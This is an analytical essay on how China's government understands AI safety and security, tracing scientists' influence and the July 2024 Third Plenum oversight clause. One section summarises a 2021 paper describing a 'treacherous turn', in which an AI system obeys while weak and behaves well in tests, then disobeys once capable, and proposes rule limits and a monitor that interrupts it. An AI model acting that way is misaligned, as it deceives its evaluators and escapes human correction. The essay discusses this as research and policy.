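# The Chinese government's concern with AI security and its 2024 call for AI safety oversight

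## What does the Chinese state mean by AI security, and who makes the policy?

The Chinese government sees artificial intelligence (AI) as both a source of economic growth and a danger to the public and to Communist Party rule. In July 2024 the Party's Central Committee, its body of senior leaders, adopted a reform programme with a short call for "oversight systems to ensure the safety of artificial intelligence". The clause did not specify which dangers the leaders had in mind. In *China’s AI Policy at the Crossroads*, Singer and Sheehan (2025) trace the tension between control and growth back to 2017, when China's top leaders began to pay close attention to AI. Policy has since shifted back and forth between the two, depending on how strong the leaders believed China's technology and economy to be.

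### One word for safety and security

The word *anquan* (安全) causes much of the difficulty in reading Chinese AI policy. It covers both protection against accidents, which English speakers tend to call "safety", and protection against enemies, which they tend to call "security". Readers can tell which one a writer means only from context. *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly* (Sheehan, 2024) uses "safety/security" where the Chinese is ambiguous.

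In documents about AI, the word has three main uses. The first is political security, which in Party usage means the security of the Party's leadership and of the socialist system. The second is the security of networks and data against hacking, theft and leaks. The Cybersecurity Law covers this, but its first article also lists national security and sovereignty over cyberspace among the law's purposes, according to the translation by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), *Cybersecurity Law* (2025). The third is the safety of AI systems themselves, which includes whether a model behaves as its makers intended and, at the extreme, whether people could lose the ability to correct or stop it.

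Officials do not separate these uses. Article 25 of the *National Security Law of the People's Republic of China* (DigiChina, 2015) lists hacking and the theft of secrets alongside the spread of "unlawful or harmful information". A Chinese official responsible for network security may therefore also be responsible for what people read online.

In October 2023 TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards, published draft requirements for generative AI services, which produce text, images, audio or video on request. The committee's English title called them "basic security requirements". CSET's translation, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Feedback)* (2023), uses "safety" instead, and explains in a note that the text deals mainly with accidents and unforeseen problems, and much less with deliberate abuse or sabotage. Readers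 would expect defences against hackers from the first title and something like product safety from the second, but the draft's 31 risks also include political content, algorithmic bias and copyright infringement.

This ambiguity has contributed to disagreement over how far Chinese and Western ideas of AI safety overlap. Sheehan sees growing evidence that Chinese scientists and officials share the Western worry about extreme risks. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) urges caution, arguing that the state still puts political control first. Seventeen Chinese companies signed a pledge on AI safety in December 2024, and ten of them also contributed to the final standard on generative AI, whose list of risks begins with violations of "core socialist values". This is good evidence that the signatories knew the political sense of the word, but weaker evidence that they meant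 nothing else by it, since a company can filter answers about Taiwan and also test its models for dangerous behaviour.

### Why political security comes first

Xi Jinping, the Party's General Secretary, set out his doctrine of "comprehensive national security" in 2014, also translated as the "total national security paradigm" or "comprehensive state security concept". It covers much more than armed defence. Xi's list that year, reproduced in the Center for Strategic Translation's *Total National Security Paradigm*, includes political and military security, the economy, culture, information, ecology and nuclear power. The Party later added fields such as food and biosecurity.

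Political security ranks above the other fields. Xi called it the "fundamental task" in the same speech, and the National Security Law of 2015 made it the foundation of all security work. The reasons appear most plainly in a 2022 textbook that the office of the Central National Security Commission and the Party's Propaganda Department produced for officials to study in groups. Political security is the only field with its own chapter, which the Center for Strategic Translation has published in English as *Uphold the Predominant Position of Political Security*.

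The textbook argues, roughly, that the Party's institutions hold the country together, so if they fail the state falls apart, and with it any hope of national revival. It says foreign and domestic "hostile forces" work constantly to bring this about through a "colour revolution", a popular uprising that topples the government. They begin with ideas, because a population that has stopped believing in the system will not defend it for long. Officials must therefore guard the internet, the schools, and religious and ethnic minorities with special care. By this reasoning, any technology that shapes what people read and believe is close to the doctrine's central concern, whatever its engineers intended.

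Greitens (2023), in *National Security after China's 20th Party Congress*, identifies two further features of the doctrine, which are that internal and external threats reinforce each other and that the state should act before threats develop. The second fits Chinese AI regulation, which often requires an assessment before a service reaches the public.

Jude Blanchette goes further in CSIS's *Third Plenum Hot Takes*, a collection by analysts at the Washington think tank. He argues that "national security" in the July 2024 decision means the security of the regime, and cites a 2021 article on the website of the Party's Organisation Department that called political security the heart of national security. This seems right as an account of priorities, but it would be misleading to read every use of *anquan* this way, because the same doctrine also covers nuclear accidents and the food supply,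 where officials are concerned with ordinary dangers to life and health. AI security can have either meaning, so a reader has to work out which one applies in each document.

### How policy moves downward

Higher-ranking Chinese policy documents usually contain fewer instructions for companies. Decisions of the Communist Party's Central Committee rank highest. Each Central Committee serves for about five years and holds several full meetings, or plenums. By custom, the third sets the direction of economic policy. The Third Plenum of 1978 launched Deng Xiaoping's market reforms. The 2024 Third Plenum adopted its decision on 18 July, after 38 drafts according to a Party website, and the Party published the text on 21 July.

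Such a decision instructs officials but has no direct force as law, so it does not bind companies until a state body acts on it. NPC Observer, a site that follows China's legislature, the National People's Congress, reports in *The NPC and the 2024 Third Plenum Decision* (2024) that the Party group inside the legislature's standing committee met the day after the plenum to study the text and called for work on the legislative tasks it set. The decision names seven laws for the legislature to write or amend, none of them about AI, and sets 2029 as the deadline for everything in it. For most other items, the legislature may pass only general provisions, or authorise a trial, and leave the details to other state bodies.

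High rank does not guarantee results either. The Third Plenum of 2013 promised that the market would play a decisive role in allocating resources and that private firms would be treated equally with state-owned ones. The 2024 decision states that the tasks set in 2013 have been accomplished overall, but Claire Reade, another of the CSIS contributors, flatly rejects that claim.

The Politburo, the smaller group at the top of the Party, has made its best-known statements on AI through study sessions. According to CSET, it holds one roughly every six weeks, with a lecture by an outside expert on a single topic and a speech by Xi. The session of April 2025 was only the second on AI, after one in October 2018. The published summary of a session creates no legal duty. According to the scholar Yiyi Lu, quoted in DigiChina's *Translation* (2018), its uses include sending signals to lower officials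 and building agreement among the leaders. Gabriel Wagner and Jason Zhou, of the AI safety organisation Concordia AI, thought it unclear whether the 2025 session would speed up new rules much. They pointed out in DigiChina's *Forum* that the agencies that write standards already had detailed work plans.

The State Council, China's cabinet, ranks below the Party bodies and turns their aims into plans. Its AI plan of July 2017 set targets for 2020, 2025 and 2030 (DigiChina, *Full Translation*, 2017). By 2030 China was to be the world's primary centre of AI innovation, with a core industry worth more than 1 trillion yuan. Five months later the industry ministry issued a three-year action plan with nearer targets, some of them measurable (DigiChina, *Translation*). A State Council plan can direct ministries, money and research programmes, but it doesn't bind firms until someone writes a rule.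 The State Council can also issue administrative regulations, which are binding. One heading in the July 2017 plan calls for "an AI security supervision and evaluation system". In 2024 the Central Committee called for something very similar in a higher-ranking document.

Binding duties on companies begin with ministry and agency rules. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) issued the first regulations aimed specifically at AI, which covered recommendation algorithms and deepfakes and required providers to carry out safety/security evaluations. Some ministry documents are not binding. In September 2021, an expert committee of the science ministry issued ethical norms in which it called for AI to always remain under human control. Sheehan classes these norms as soft law from a single ministry, and a company that ignored them faced no penalty under the norms alone.

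Technical standards come last. On their own they are often only recommendations, but a rule can make them compulsory, as happened with TC260's requirements for generative AI. A provider must file its service with the authorities before launch. Under the draft requirements, which CSET translated, the provider first assesses itself against every item and then submits the results with its application, so a committee of specialists writes the test that a product has to pass. The introduction to CSET's *National Standard of the People's Republic of China*, a translation of the final version, says it is unclear how far the stricter measures can be enforced when Chinese firms compete so hard and replace their models so quickly.

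### The agencies

The CAC is the main regulator of the internet and of public AI services, and model developers file with it. TC260 writes the technical standards that fill in the details of the CAC's rules. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology oversees industrial development, including AI. The Ministry of Science and Technology handles research programmes and has sponsored work on AI ethics. The National Development and Reform Commission handles economic planning.

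The Ministry of State Security (MSS) is China's civilian intelligence and counter-espionage service. *Counter-Espionage and State Security* (Greitens, 2025) traces it to a 1983 merger of the police's counter-intelligence department with a Party investigation department. One motive was fear of foreign infiltration as China opened its economy. The ministry has kept that domestic focus, and political security remains among its tasks. Its current head, Chen Yixin, was once a senior aide to Xi. Under him the secretive ministry has begun to address the public, and since July 2023 it has run an account on the social network WeChat to warn citizens about spies.

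Several of these bodies want to lead on AI, Sheehan reports, and they would have to bargain at length before creating any new institution. The 2017 plan put the office responsible for carrying it out in the science ministry, but the CAC wrote the first binding rules, which dealt with online content, its own field. Safety standards are also part of a larger industrial programme. CSET's *Chinese Generative AI Safety Standards* includes national guidelines from July 2024 that steer the writing of all AI standards, whether or not they concern safety.

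Security and economic officials also send conflicting messages. At one China Development Forum, a yearly meeting with foreign business leaders, Premier Li Qiang and his economic officials stressed how open China was. Meanwhile, the MSS posted a warning about espionage by foreign consultancies. Greitens suggests that either the officials coordinated poorly or the ministry was willing to contradict the others in public, but the episode does not show which explanation is right.

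### "Safe, reliable and controllable"

Chinese officials have used the phrase *anquan, kekao, kekong* (安全、可靠、可控) about AI through several generations of the technology. DigiChina translated it as "safe, reliable, and controllable" in the 2017 plan and as "secure, reliable, and controllable" in Xi's speech to the Politburo a year later.

The word "controllable" had appeared earlier in the National Security Law of 2015, which required core information technology and critical infrastructure to be "secure and controllable". A news report on the law's passage said the stated purpose was to protect China's sovereignty over its cyberspace (Bodeen, 2015). Article 24 also called for faster development of "indigenous, controllable" technologies. The concern in this law was that foreign suppliers might control the technology.

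Xi's 2018 speech fits the same pattern. He asked officials to protect the people's interests and national security and to keep AI secure, reliable and controllable. Earlier in the speech, he said that core AI technologies must be "firmly grasped in our own hands", in DigiChina's translation. Sheehan concludes that the phrase "secure, reliable and controllable" was, in its early years, about national security and sovereign control, and very little about the technical safety of the systems.

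In the 2017 plan, however, the phrase closes a paragraph about lost jobs, legal problems, invasions of privacy and strains on international norms, and that paragraph does not mention foreign suppliers. So from the start the phrase was also used to express a hope that AI would not upset society or make it harder to govern. It does not refer to a machine that escapes its operators in either passage. The closest the plan comes to that is a passing mention of "robot alienation" as a subject for international study.

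Xi repeated the phrase in an April 2025 speech that also used a related term, *zizhu kekong* (自主可控). CSET translates this as "autonomously controllable", and Xi applied it to an AI system built on China's own advanced chips and basic software. The editor of the DigiChina forum takes it to mean freedom from troublesome foreign dependence. The term is part of the drive for self-reliance in "chokehold technologies", which Asia Society's *Decoding Chinese Politics* (2024) links to Xi's wish to reduce American leverage over China. Because *zizhu kekong* explicitly means independence from foreigners, the older phrase can have other meanings. When an official text asks for "controllable" AI, readers can tell only from context whether it means Chinese control of the technology or human control of AI systems.

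## How did concern about advanced AI reach China's leaders?

Between 2018 and mid-2024, the fear that people could lose control of advanced AI spread from a small group of Chinese scientists to the country's diplomats, and Xi Jinping then put forward a document that mentions it. Several of the scientists advised the government, but it is harder to show that they persuaded the leaders, because the Party keeps its internal discussions secret. The American company OpenAI's release of the chatbot ChatGPT in late 2022 would have drawn the leaders' attention to AI whatever the scientists said.

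### Gao Wen and the 2021 paper

Gao Wen, a computer scientist at Peking University, lectured the Politburo at its study session on AI on 31 October 2018. He also sat on the committee of experts that the government had formed that year to help carry out its 2017 AI plan, as DigiChina notes in its translation of the session's summary. According to CSET, no other scientist lectured the Politburo on AI until Zheng Nanning of Xi'an Jiaotong University in April 2025.

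State media reported Xi's speech at the 2018 session in detail but included almost none of Gao's lecture. Xi asked officials to "strengthen the analysis and prevention of potential risks" from AI but did not name the risks, so outsiders cannot tell whether Gao had spoken about machines that escape human control. Tan Tieniu, a computer vision specialist at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, also lectured the standing committee of the national legislature on AI's development and its effects on society. DigiChina published his talk in English as *Read What Top Chinese Officials Are Hearing About AI Competition and Policy*.

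By then, some Chinese researchers had begun to discuss artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that could handle many kinds of intellectual task instead of one. In 2015 Huang Tiejun, a colleague of Gao's at Peking University, asked whether people could build a "superbrain". He was hopeful about the outcome but admitted he might be too optimistic. In 2018 the magazine of the China Computer Federation printed two opposing articles. Zhou Zhihua advised against working on AGI and wrote that mainstream researchers did not aim to build it. Huang replied that nobody could halt the evolution of intelligence. Wang (2020), in *人工智能风险研究* ("Research on AI Risk"), treated "strong AI" as the major risk of the future. Wang, who works at an institute for the history of science, doubted that ethical codes or self-regulation by companies would contain it.

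Gao joined the discussion in June 2021 with *Technical Countermeasures for Security Risks of Artificial General Intelligence* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2021), which set out how AGI might go wrong and what engineers could do about it. Huang and Gao are the last two of its seven authors. The Chinese Academy of Engineering funded the work through an advisory project on the safety/security and "autonomously controllable" (*zizhu kekong*) development of AI. The academy was therefore studying how to keep AI under human control and how to end China's dependence on foreign suppliers as part of the same project.

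Liu and colleagues trace the danger of AGI to three properties. The first is that people cannot see how a modern AI system reaches its answers. If it diagnoses a patient, doctors can measure how often it is right, but they do not know which facts it relied on. The second is that algorithms and hardware fail in ways their designers did not foresee, as a European rocket did when its data had more digits than the hardware could handle. The third is what the authors call autonomous consciousness. A system able to redesign itself could use each improvement to make the next one faster, until it was far beyond human understanding.

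Engineers normally judge a product by testing it, but Liu and colleagues think this could fail with AGI, because a sufficiently capable system can vary its strategy to suit its situation. Good behaviour in early tests would then be weak evidence of how the system will behave later. They use the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term "treacherous turn" for the point at which a machine that obeyed people while it was weak becomes strong enough to disobey.

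For the research stage, the authors propose work on interpretability (methods for seeing how a model reaches its results) and common standards for model design, training, data and security. They also want hard limits on behaviour. In their design, a "value network" guides an "action network". Because they consider the value network too complex to constrain directly, engineers would write explicit rules for the action network and apply them to every action. A separate monitor would watch the running system and interrupt it if it acted against human values.

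For the stage when people are using AGI, the authors review four of Bostrom's ideas for giving a machine safe motives. Designers could write rules or goals into it, limit its ambitions, start from an agent with acceptable motives and make it more intelligent, or specify a procedure for the machine to work out the right norms itself. The authors see problems with several of these. A machine with the goal of making people smile might stimulate their muscles, and an agent's good motives might not survive a large gain in intelligence. The authors therefore turn to teaching the machine human values, and add recommendations on international cooperation and training specialists.

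Liu and colleagues expect that if AI ever sets off an intelligence explosion, a runaway cycle of self-improvement, the "default result will inevitably be catastrophic". They want people to design a controlled explosion, with the right foundations in place before it starts, but they do not ask researchers to stop.

Little of this was new outside China. The reference list of *Technical Countermeasures for Security Risks of Artificial General Intelligence* includes Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, Max Tegmark's *Life 3.0* and a well-known 2016 paper on AI safety by Dario Amodei and others. Parts of the argument are also muddled. *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?*, an essay on Huang and two other researchers, criticises the paper for calling evolutionary algorithms a feasible way to instil human values and then concluding, one paragraph later, that only a simulation of the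 whole brain would work. The paper also concludes that AGI should serve people passively and not learn on its own initiative, after recommending that it be built on meta-learning, a method for making machines better at learning.

Sheehan considers the paper notable because Gao is influential in both technical and political circles. The paper is good evidence that a scientist with access to the Politburo took catastrophic risk seriously by 2021. It also suggests that few of his colleagues did, since the authors complain that Chinese researchers and companies cared more about developing AI than about the safety/security of AGI.

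### How scientists advise the government

In September 2021, three months after the paper came out, the science ministry's expert committee on AI governance issued six ethical norms. Xue Lan, one of China's most influential scholars of technology policy, chaired the committee. The norms include a call to "ensure that AI is always under human control". Sheehan sees this as the first hint that worries about frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of the day, had entered policy.

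Apart from the timing, there is little evidence of a connection with Gao's paper. Gao and Huang belonged to a different advisory committee, attached to the 2017 plan, and their paper words the point about control differently. The idea also did not spread quickly to other parts of the government. When the CAC wrote its rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes over the following year, its safety/security evaluations dealt with politically sensitive content and users' rights.

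The norms do show how a scholarly concern usually enters a Chinese policy document. Academics fill most of the government's advisory bodies, and officials consult them when developing policy. Technology executives often dominate the debate in the United States, but Sheehan thinks Chinese executives are less eager and less able to shape the debate in China. He told Colville (2024), in *How China Thinks About AI Safety*, that professors at Peking and Tsinghua universities had "definitely" advised on AI regulations. He also mentioned the heads of two state-backed laboratories, Zhang Hongjiang of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI) and Zhou Bowen of the Shanghai AI Lab.

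Executives have occasionally warned about advanced AI. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #1* reported that Robin Li, who runs the search company Baidu, cautioned in 2023 against losing control of it. But an executive who gives a speech has less opportunity to shape a regulation than a professor whom the ministry has asked to comment on the draft.

The professors in turn follow foreign debates closely. Sheehan's research describes Chinese academics, journalists and corporate researchers who absorb those debates and bring them into rulemaking. *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse* (AI Frontiers, 2026), a later survey of 61 mainland Chinese articles and posts about four Western essays on advanced AI, gives some idea of how easily the arguments spread. In 85 per cent of the articles and posts, the writers took no position on the essay's claims, and most left out the US-China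 rivalry, a central theme of all four essays. The survey covers readers of technology media after the period in question, so it cannot show what officials read in 2021 or 2023.

### ChatGPT and the leaders' statements of 2023

OpenAI released ChatGPT five days after the CAC issued its rules on deepfakes. Sheehan told Colville that the chatbot upset the assumptions behind those rules, and within months the agency wrote a separate regulation for generative AI. According to Sheehan, the Party's top leaders also changed their view of AI in this period, from mainly a problem of managing public opinion, which they could leave to the CAC, to a matter of national power in which they wanted to be more directly involved.

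The Politburo discussed general artificial intelligence on 28 April 2023, at a meeting on the economy. According to CGTN's English summary, *China to speed up high-quality development, deepen opening-up in economic work* (2023), officials should attach importance to general AI, create an environment for innovation and "pay attention to risk prevention". This line comes straight after the summary's points on electric vehicles, charging stations and the power grid. According to Heide, in *Beijing Policy Interest in General Artificial Intelligence is Growing*, no previous summary of a Politburo meeting had promoted general AI.

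Reporters put more weight on the last few words. The South China Morning Post's *China's leadership wants to embrace AI advances but also control risks* opened with the statement that leaders had "gone public with their concerns" about AGI. The Chinese term, *tongyong rengong zhineng* (通用人工智能), can mean either AGI or general-purpose AI, which would include a chatbot like ChatGPT. The Politburo did not define the term or name a single risk. It is safer to read the Politburo's sentence as a decision to catch up, with a reminder to be careful.

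Beijing's city government followed the same order of priorities in the weeks after the meeting. Its two plans for general AI, which Heide summarises, are largely about the shortage of computing power and good training data, but they also include safety measures. The city wanted independent non-profit bodies to develop tests for models, and more research on "intent alignment", which means getting a model to do what people actually intend. City officials had picked up this term from Western AI safety research within months of ChatGPT's release. The plans also address a much older worry about public opinion. Models with "social mobilisation capabilities", meaning those able to influence public opinion on a large scale, must pass security assessments by regulators.

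That older worry was more prominent on 30 May 2023, when Xi chaired the National Security Commission's first meeting since the previous autumn's Party congress. Xinhua's *Xi urges accelerated efforts to modernize national security system, capacity* (2023) has one sentence on AI, in which the commission urges officials to "safeguard political security and improve the security governance of internet data and artificial intelligence". The commission also told officials to prepare for "worst-case and extreme-case scenarios" in national security as a whole, not specifically in AI.

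AP's *China warns of artificial intelligence risks, calls for beefed-up national security measures* (2023) put AI in the headline, which was fair as news because the commission had singled out few other subjects. But the commission had not said that AI might escape human control. It had mentioned AI alongside internet data, in a sentence that began with political security. The commission was extending Xi's existing security doctrine to a new technology. The translation of *anquan*, which can mean "safety" or "security", is again a difficulty. Heide quotes Xi as calling for "a raised level of AI safety governance", apparently in the same statement that Xinhua translated with "security".

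### The scientists' public warnings

Chinese scientists became much more outspoken in the same months. Huang and Zeng Yi, who directs a centre for AI ethics and governance at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, signed the March 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in training models more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4. In June, BAAI held a full day of talks on frontier AI safety, where prominent Chinese computer scientists met their Western peers. BAAI is a state-backed non-profit laboratory that has built large models itself, and Huang led it for years.

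The forum took place after the Politburo and the National Security Commission issued their statements, so it cannot have prompted them. Earlier speeches and private advice could have, but no public record shows that they did.

Andrew Yao was the most influential of those who spoke about the risks. He spent thirty years at American universities, won the Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science, and returned to China in 2004 to teach at Tsinghua University. Graduates of his highly selective "Yao Class" have founded several of the country's leading AI companies. Yao had mentioned AI safety in talks since about 2020, and did so more often and more urgently in 2023. Zhang Ya-Qin, a former president of Baidu, also spoke publicly about the risks that year.

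On 18 July 2023, a Chinese scientist and a Chinese diplomat both spoke to the United Nations Security Council about losing control of AI. Zeng, the scientist, said that AI carried a risk of human extinction in both the short and the long term, and that humanity had not yet given a superintelligence any practical reason to protect it. China's ambassador, Zhang Jun, compared uncontrolled AI to a "runaway wild horse" and asked states to make sure that people could "press the stop button at critical moments". The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that campaigns for international limits on advanced AI, selected excerpts from both speeches for its *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) to show that China is willing to cooperate.

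Unlike Zeng, who spoke as an expert and could not commit the government to anything, the ambassador spoke for the state. Concordia AI took the ambassador's remarks as a sign that officials knew of the extreme risks and were concerned about them, but added that nobody could yet say whether they would act, or how fast.

In October 2023, Yao and Xue Lan co-wrote "Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress" with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI. The paper is much blunter than anything the Chinese government has published. It warns that unchecked progress could end in "a large-scale loss of life" and even human extinction, and calls on large technology companies to spend a third of their AI research budgets on safety. Xue's involvement matters because he had chaired the committee that wrote the 2021 norms. Yao, Xue and Zeng all later took leading roles in China's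 AI safety association, which launched in February 2025, according to Carnegie Endowment (2025).

Shortly after the paper appeared, Yao and three other Chinese computer scientists attended the first of the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between senior Chinese and Western researchers. Everyone there signed a joint statement on how to reduce the risks of frontier AI. At the second meeting, in Beijing in March 2024, participants produced a list of "red lines" that developers should not cross. This time the signatories included Zhang Peng, the chief executive of Zhipu AI. Two months later, at a summit in Seoul, Zhipu became the first Chinese company to sign the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, a set of voluntary promises about safeguards on large models.

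Chinese universities were also publishing more technical work on making models reliable and keeping them in line with human intentions. The leading Chinese companies published little of it, unlike their American competitors. Much of the Chinese concern about frontier AI before July 2024 therefore came from people who were not selling AI products.

### Xi's initiative and the Bletchley Declaration

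In October 2023, Xi introduced the Global AI Governance Initiative, a short statement of the principles that China wants other countries to accept. It includes a call to "ensure that AI always remains under human control". Xue's committee had used almost the same words two years earlier. Sheehan concludes that the Party's top leadership had now endorsed the principle.

Xi's initiative also has other purposes. According to the extracts in MIRI's memo, China supports UN discussions on a new international institution to govern AI. China has much more influence in the UN, where it has a permanent seat on the Security Council and many developing countries as partners, than it would have in a Western-led group. The sentence on human control may be sincere and still serve this diplomatic aim.

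A few weeks later, Britain held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. China sent Wu Zhaohui, a vice-minister of science and technology and a former AI researcher. It signed the Bletchley Declaration with 28 other parties, including the United States and the European Union. The signatories recognised the risks of frontier AI and agreed that they needed to cooperate on them.

China gave up nothing by signing the Bletchley declaration, which placed no new requirements on anyone. Sheehan notes that Chinese officials had often worried that other countries would shut them out of setting the rules for AI, and refusing to attend would have made that more likely. He therefore treats Bletchley as a significant marker but not as proof of concern at the highest level. His caution seems right, because a government that only wanted a say in the rules would also have signed.

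### Disagreement among the scientists

Chinese scientists have never agreed on how soon the extreme dangers of AI might arrive or how much attention they deserve. Zhang Bo, who helped found AI research at Tsinghua in 1978, wrote in 2018 that existing methods were flawed and that true AI was still very far off. He thought the urgent problems were deepfake fraud, biased algorithms and neural networks that behave unpredictably. In a 2022 speech he said people had expected to lose control of machines once they became intelligent, but had "already lost control" while they were still rudimentary. At that time he dismissed the danger that someone would use AI to make weapons. Zhang is also chief scientist of RealAI, which sells security for AI systems, so he has a commercial reason to stress present-day faults.

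Huang expects AGI around 2045. Although he signed the letter calling for a pause, he later argued that researchers should speed up work on defences instead of slowing AI down, saying that the answer to a sharp spear was a stronger shield. *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* points out that BAAI has not been a major producer of safety research. The essay also says that some experts may talk about AI safety to be seen among the world's far-sighted scientists. It rejects the idea that they do so to deceive foreigners, because most of their remarks were in Chinese, for Chinese audiences.

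The differences were visible at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2024, which gave the subject its largest platform in China up to then. Premier Li Qiang gave the opening remarks, and the city's Party secretary announced a "Shanghai Declaration on Global AI Governance". On 5 July Concordia AI hosted a forum on frontier AI safety, whose speakers included Gao, Zhang Ya-Qin, Zeng, Zhou Bowen and Bengio.

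At the conference Gao, whose paper had warned of catastrophe three years earlier, described AGI as a distant possibility. These views are compatible, since a disaster can be both severe and distant, but they lead to different policies. Yao and Zhou wanted researchers to shift urgently towards safety. Zhou has proposed that safety should improve at the same rate as capability. His laboratory has become one of the country's most active in safety research, and at the conference it published a report with influential policy advisers that asked governments to fund safety tools as public goods. But the conference was Zhou's first public appearance as the laboratory's director, so he is an unlikely source of the leadership's earlier statements.

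Sheehan, who spoke on a panel at the conference, told Colville that the organisers also wanted foreigners to come away thinking of China as open, responsible and a leader in parts of the field. The conference came too late to explain much of what followed, because the Central Committee adopted its decision, with the oversight clause, less than two weeks after Concordia's forum.

### Did the scientists persuade the leaders?

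Nobody outside the leadership can answer this directly. When Colville asked how well the Party's top officials understood AI, Sheehan replied that "we don't really know". He thinks Yao is among the scientists whom officials listen to most, but says he has to infer whether Yao's warnings about AI reach the leaders at all. Xi once wrote to congratulate Yao on twenty years of work in China. The letter is a sign of Yao's standing, but Xi could have sent it without sharing Yao's fears about AI.

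The best evidence of influence is the wording about human control. A committee of scholars used it in 2021, Ambassador Zhang Jun expressed the same idea in July 2023, and Xi's initiative repeated the phrase that October. The scholars are the most likely source of the explicit reference to humans, though perhaps not the only one. Officials had used the word "controllable" for years and could have arrived at the phrase on their own, but their older slogan didn't specify who should have control. In his speech, Zhang also asked states to ensure that "autonomous machine killing does not occur", so Chinese diplomats may have had weapons in mind as much as superintelligence.

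The State Council's 2017 plan already covered AI security in general, before the scientists' campaign began. An "AI Security White Paper" by a leading Chinese think tank, which DigiChina translated in part, shows what officials and their advisers tended to mean by the term in those years. It shows knowledge of the Western debate, citing the Asilomar Principles, a list of 23 principles for AI that Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk helped to launch in 2017. The dangers it describes are opaque algorithms, dependence on data and malicious use against cyberspace and society. These concerns alone could have led China's leaders to ask for "risk prevention" in April 2023.

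ChatGPT's release explains the timing better than the scientists' warnings do. Gao warned of catastrophe in 2021 without any visible response from the Politburo, which did not take up general AI until five months after the release. The release also changed the scientists' behaviour, so it may have increased both their warnings and the leaders' interest. But it does not explain where the concern with human control came from, because the science ministry's committee had written about that more than a year before ChatGPT existed.

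China's wish for a voice in international rules explains why it signed the Bletchley Declaration and accounts for much of Xi's initiative. It explains little about the 2021 norms or a city plan for alignment research, since other governments had asked for neither. In 2023, the clearest official language about human control was addressed to foreign audiences, in a speech to the Security Council and a proposal to other governments. The leaders were less explicit with their own officials that spring, when they asked for "risk prevention" as part of an economic programme and for better "security governance" of AI alongside political security.

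## What did the July 2024 decision call for?

The oversight clause, 建立人工智能安全监管制度 (*jianli rengong zhineng anquan jianguan zhidu*), is twelve characters long. It ends paragraph 51 of the July 2024 decision, following a call to strengthen cybersecurity in the same sentence. The Central Committee did not define AI safety there or give an example of what might go wrong, so readers could take the clause as a precaution against disasters, a response to lost jobs and invasions of privacy, or a further means of political control.

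### The wording

The Party's Institute of Party History and Literature produced the official English version of the CPC Central Committee's *Resolution of the Central Committee of the Communist Party of China* (2024), which reads "institute oversight systems to ensure the safety of artificial intelligence". Sheehan suggests a more direct translation: "Establish an AI safety supervision and regulation system." The Chinese calls for regulation but has no word for "ensure", so the official English is more definite about the result. The Chinese noun also has no plural form here, so the official "systems" is not evidence that the leaders wanted several schemes.

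In the Chinese text of paragraph 51, the drafters used the verb "establish" (*jianli*, 建立) only for AI. For emergencies, workplace accidents, food and drugs, biological hazards and cybersecurity, they used verbs such as "improve" and "strengthen", which implies that some system already existed.

This seems odd, because the CAC already had AI rules in force. Either the leaders did not count those rules as a system for AI safety, or they wanted something broader. According to the published summary of the Politburo's April 2025 study session, Xi asked officials to "improve" (完善, *wanshan*) the institutions that regulate AI. He may have thought by then that a system existed, but Party drafters choose such verbs partly out of habit, and Xi was talking about AI regulation in general.

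*Jianguan* (监管) combines supervision and regulation. The English word "oversight" can mean little more than keeping watch, but *jianguan* is also the ordinary word for what financial regulators do. The official translators rendered it as "regulatory" in the passage on finance that NPC Observer reproduces, "monitoring" for biological hazards and "oversight" for AI. Chinese officials who read the clause could therefore reasonably expect binding rules as well as observation. However, the drafters asked for early warning and risk prevention in biosafety, but neither in AI.

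The last word, *zhidu* (制度), means a settled set of rules or an institution. Officials could create one through a law, a group of agency rules or a new regulatory body, and the word does not indicate which.

*Anquan* (安全) is the hardest word to translate because it can mean either "safety" or "security". The official translators decided case by case. In paragraph 51 they wrote "workplace safety", "food and drug safety" and "cybersecurity". For biological hazards, they translated a single Chinese term as "biosafety and biosecurity". They could have used both words for AI too but wrote only "safety", which is fairly good evidence of how one Party institution understood the clause. The translators were writing for foreigners, though, while Chinese officials work from the Chinese text. BNN Bloomberg's *Highlights of China CPC Third Plenum's Resolution on Reforms* (2024), which came out on the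 day the Party published the decision, instead has "AI security supervision system".

### Where the clause stands

The decision has fifteen parts and sixty paragraphs. Part XIII, on national security, opens with an instruction to apply Xi's "holistic approach to national security", another translation of the doctrine that puts political security first. Paragraph 51, the second of four in this part, is titled "Improving the public security governance mechanisms". "Public security" may make English readers think of the police, but the Chinese term, *gonggong anquan* (公共安全), can equally mean public safety.

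The contents of the paragraph fit "public safety" better, because most of them are dangers that can injure or kill many people without anyone intending it. The paragraph begins with major emergencies and disaster relief. It then covers workplace accidents, including investigations into who was responsible, followed by food and drugs, biological hazards, cybersecurity and AI.

The Central Committee dealt with generative AI separately, in paragraph 40, in the part on culture. According to the official English text, officials should combine the functions of developing and managing online content, and bring media communication and online public opinion under integrated management. In the next sentence, the Committee asks them to "improve the mechanisms for developing and managing generative artificial intelligence". The paragraph then covers the online environment and the protection of minors.

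The two passages on AI have little wording in common. The passage on generative AI uses "improve", probably because the CAC's regulation on it had been in force for nearly a year. It also uses *guanli* (管理), a general word for management, instead of *jianguan*, puts development before management, and leaves out *anquan*. Responsibility for what chatbots tell the public therefore fell mainly to the officials who manage the media and the internet.

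Sheehan concludes from this layout that the leaders meant large-scale threats to the public, similar to natural disasters, industrial accidents or epidemics. He is confident that the clause does not refer to AI-generated content. He also told Colville that some official explanations published afterwards described AI safety in terms the Party had previously used for large industrial accidents.

China Media Project, in an article on the first AI Safety Governance Framework, instead links the two passages, treating the oversight system as part of the effort to manage generative AI. The passages are eleven paragraphs apart and in different parts of the decision, which counts against this reading. But China Media Project is right that the same officials could end up handling both. TC260 wrote the framework in September 2024 under the CAC, which also enforces the rules on chatbots.

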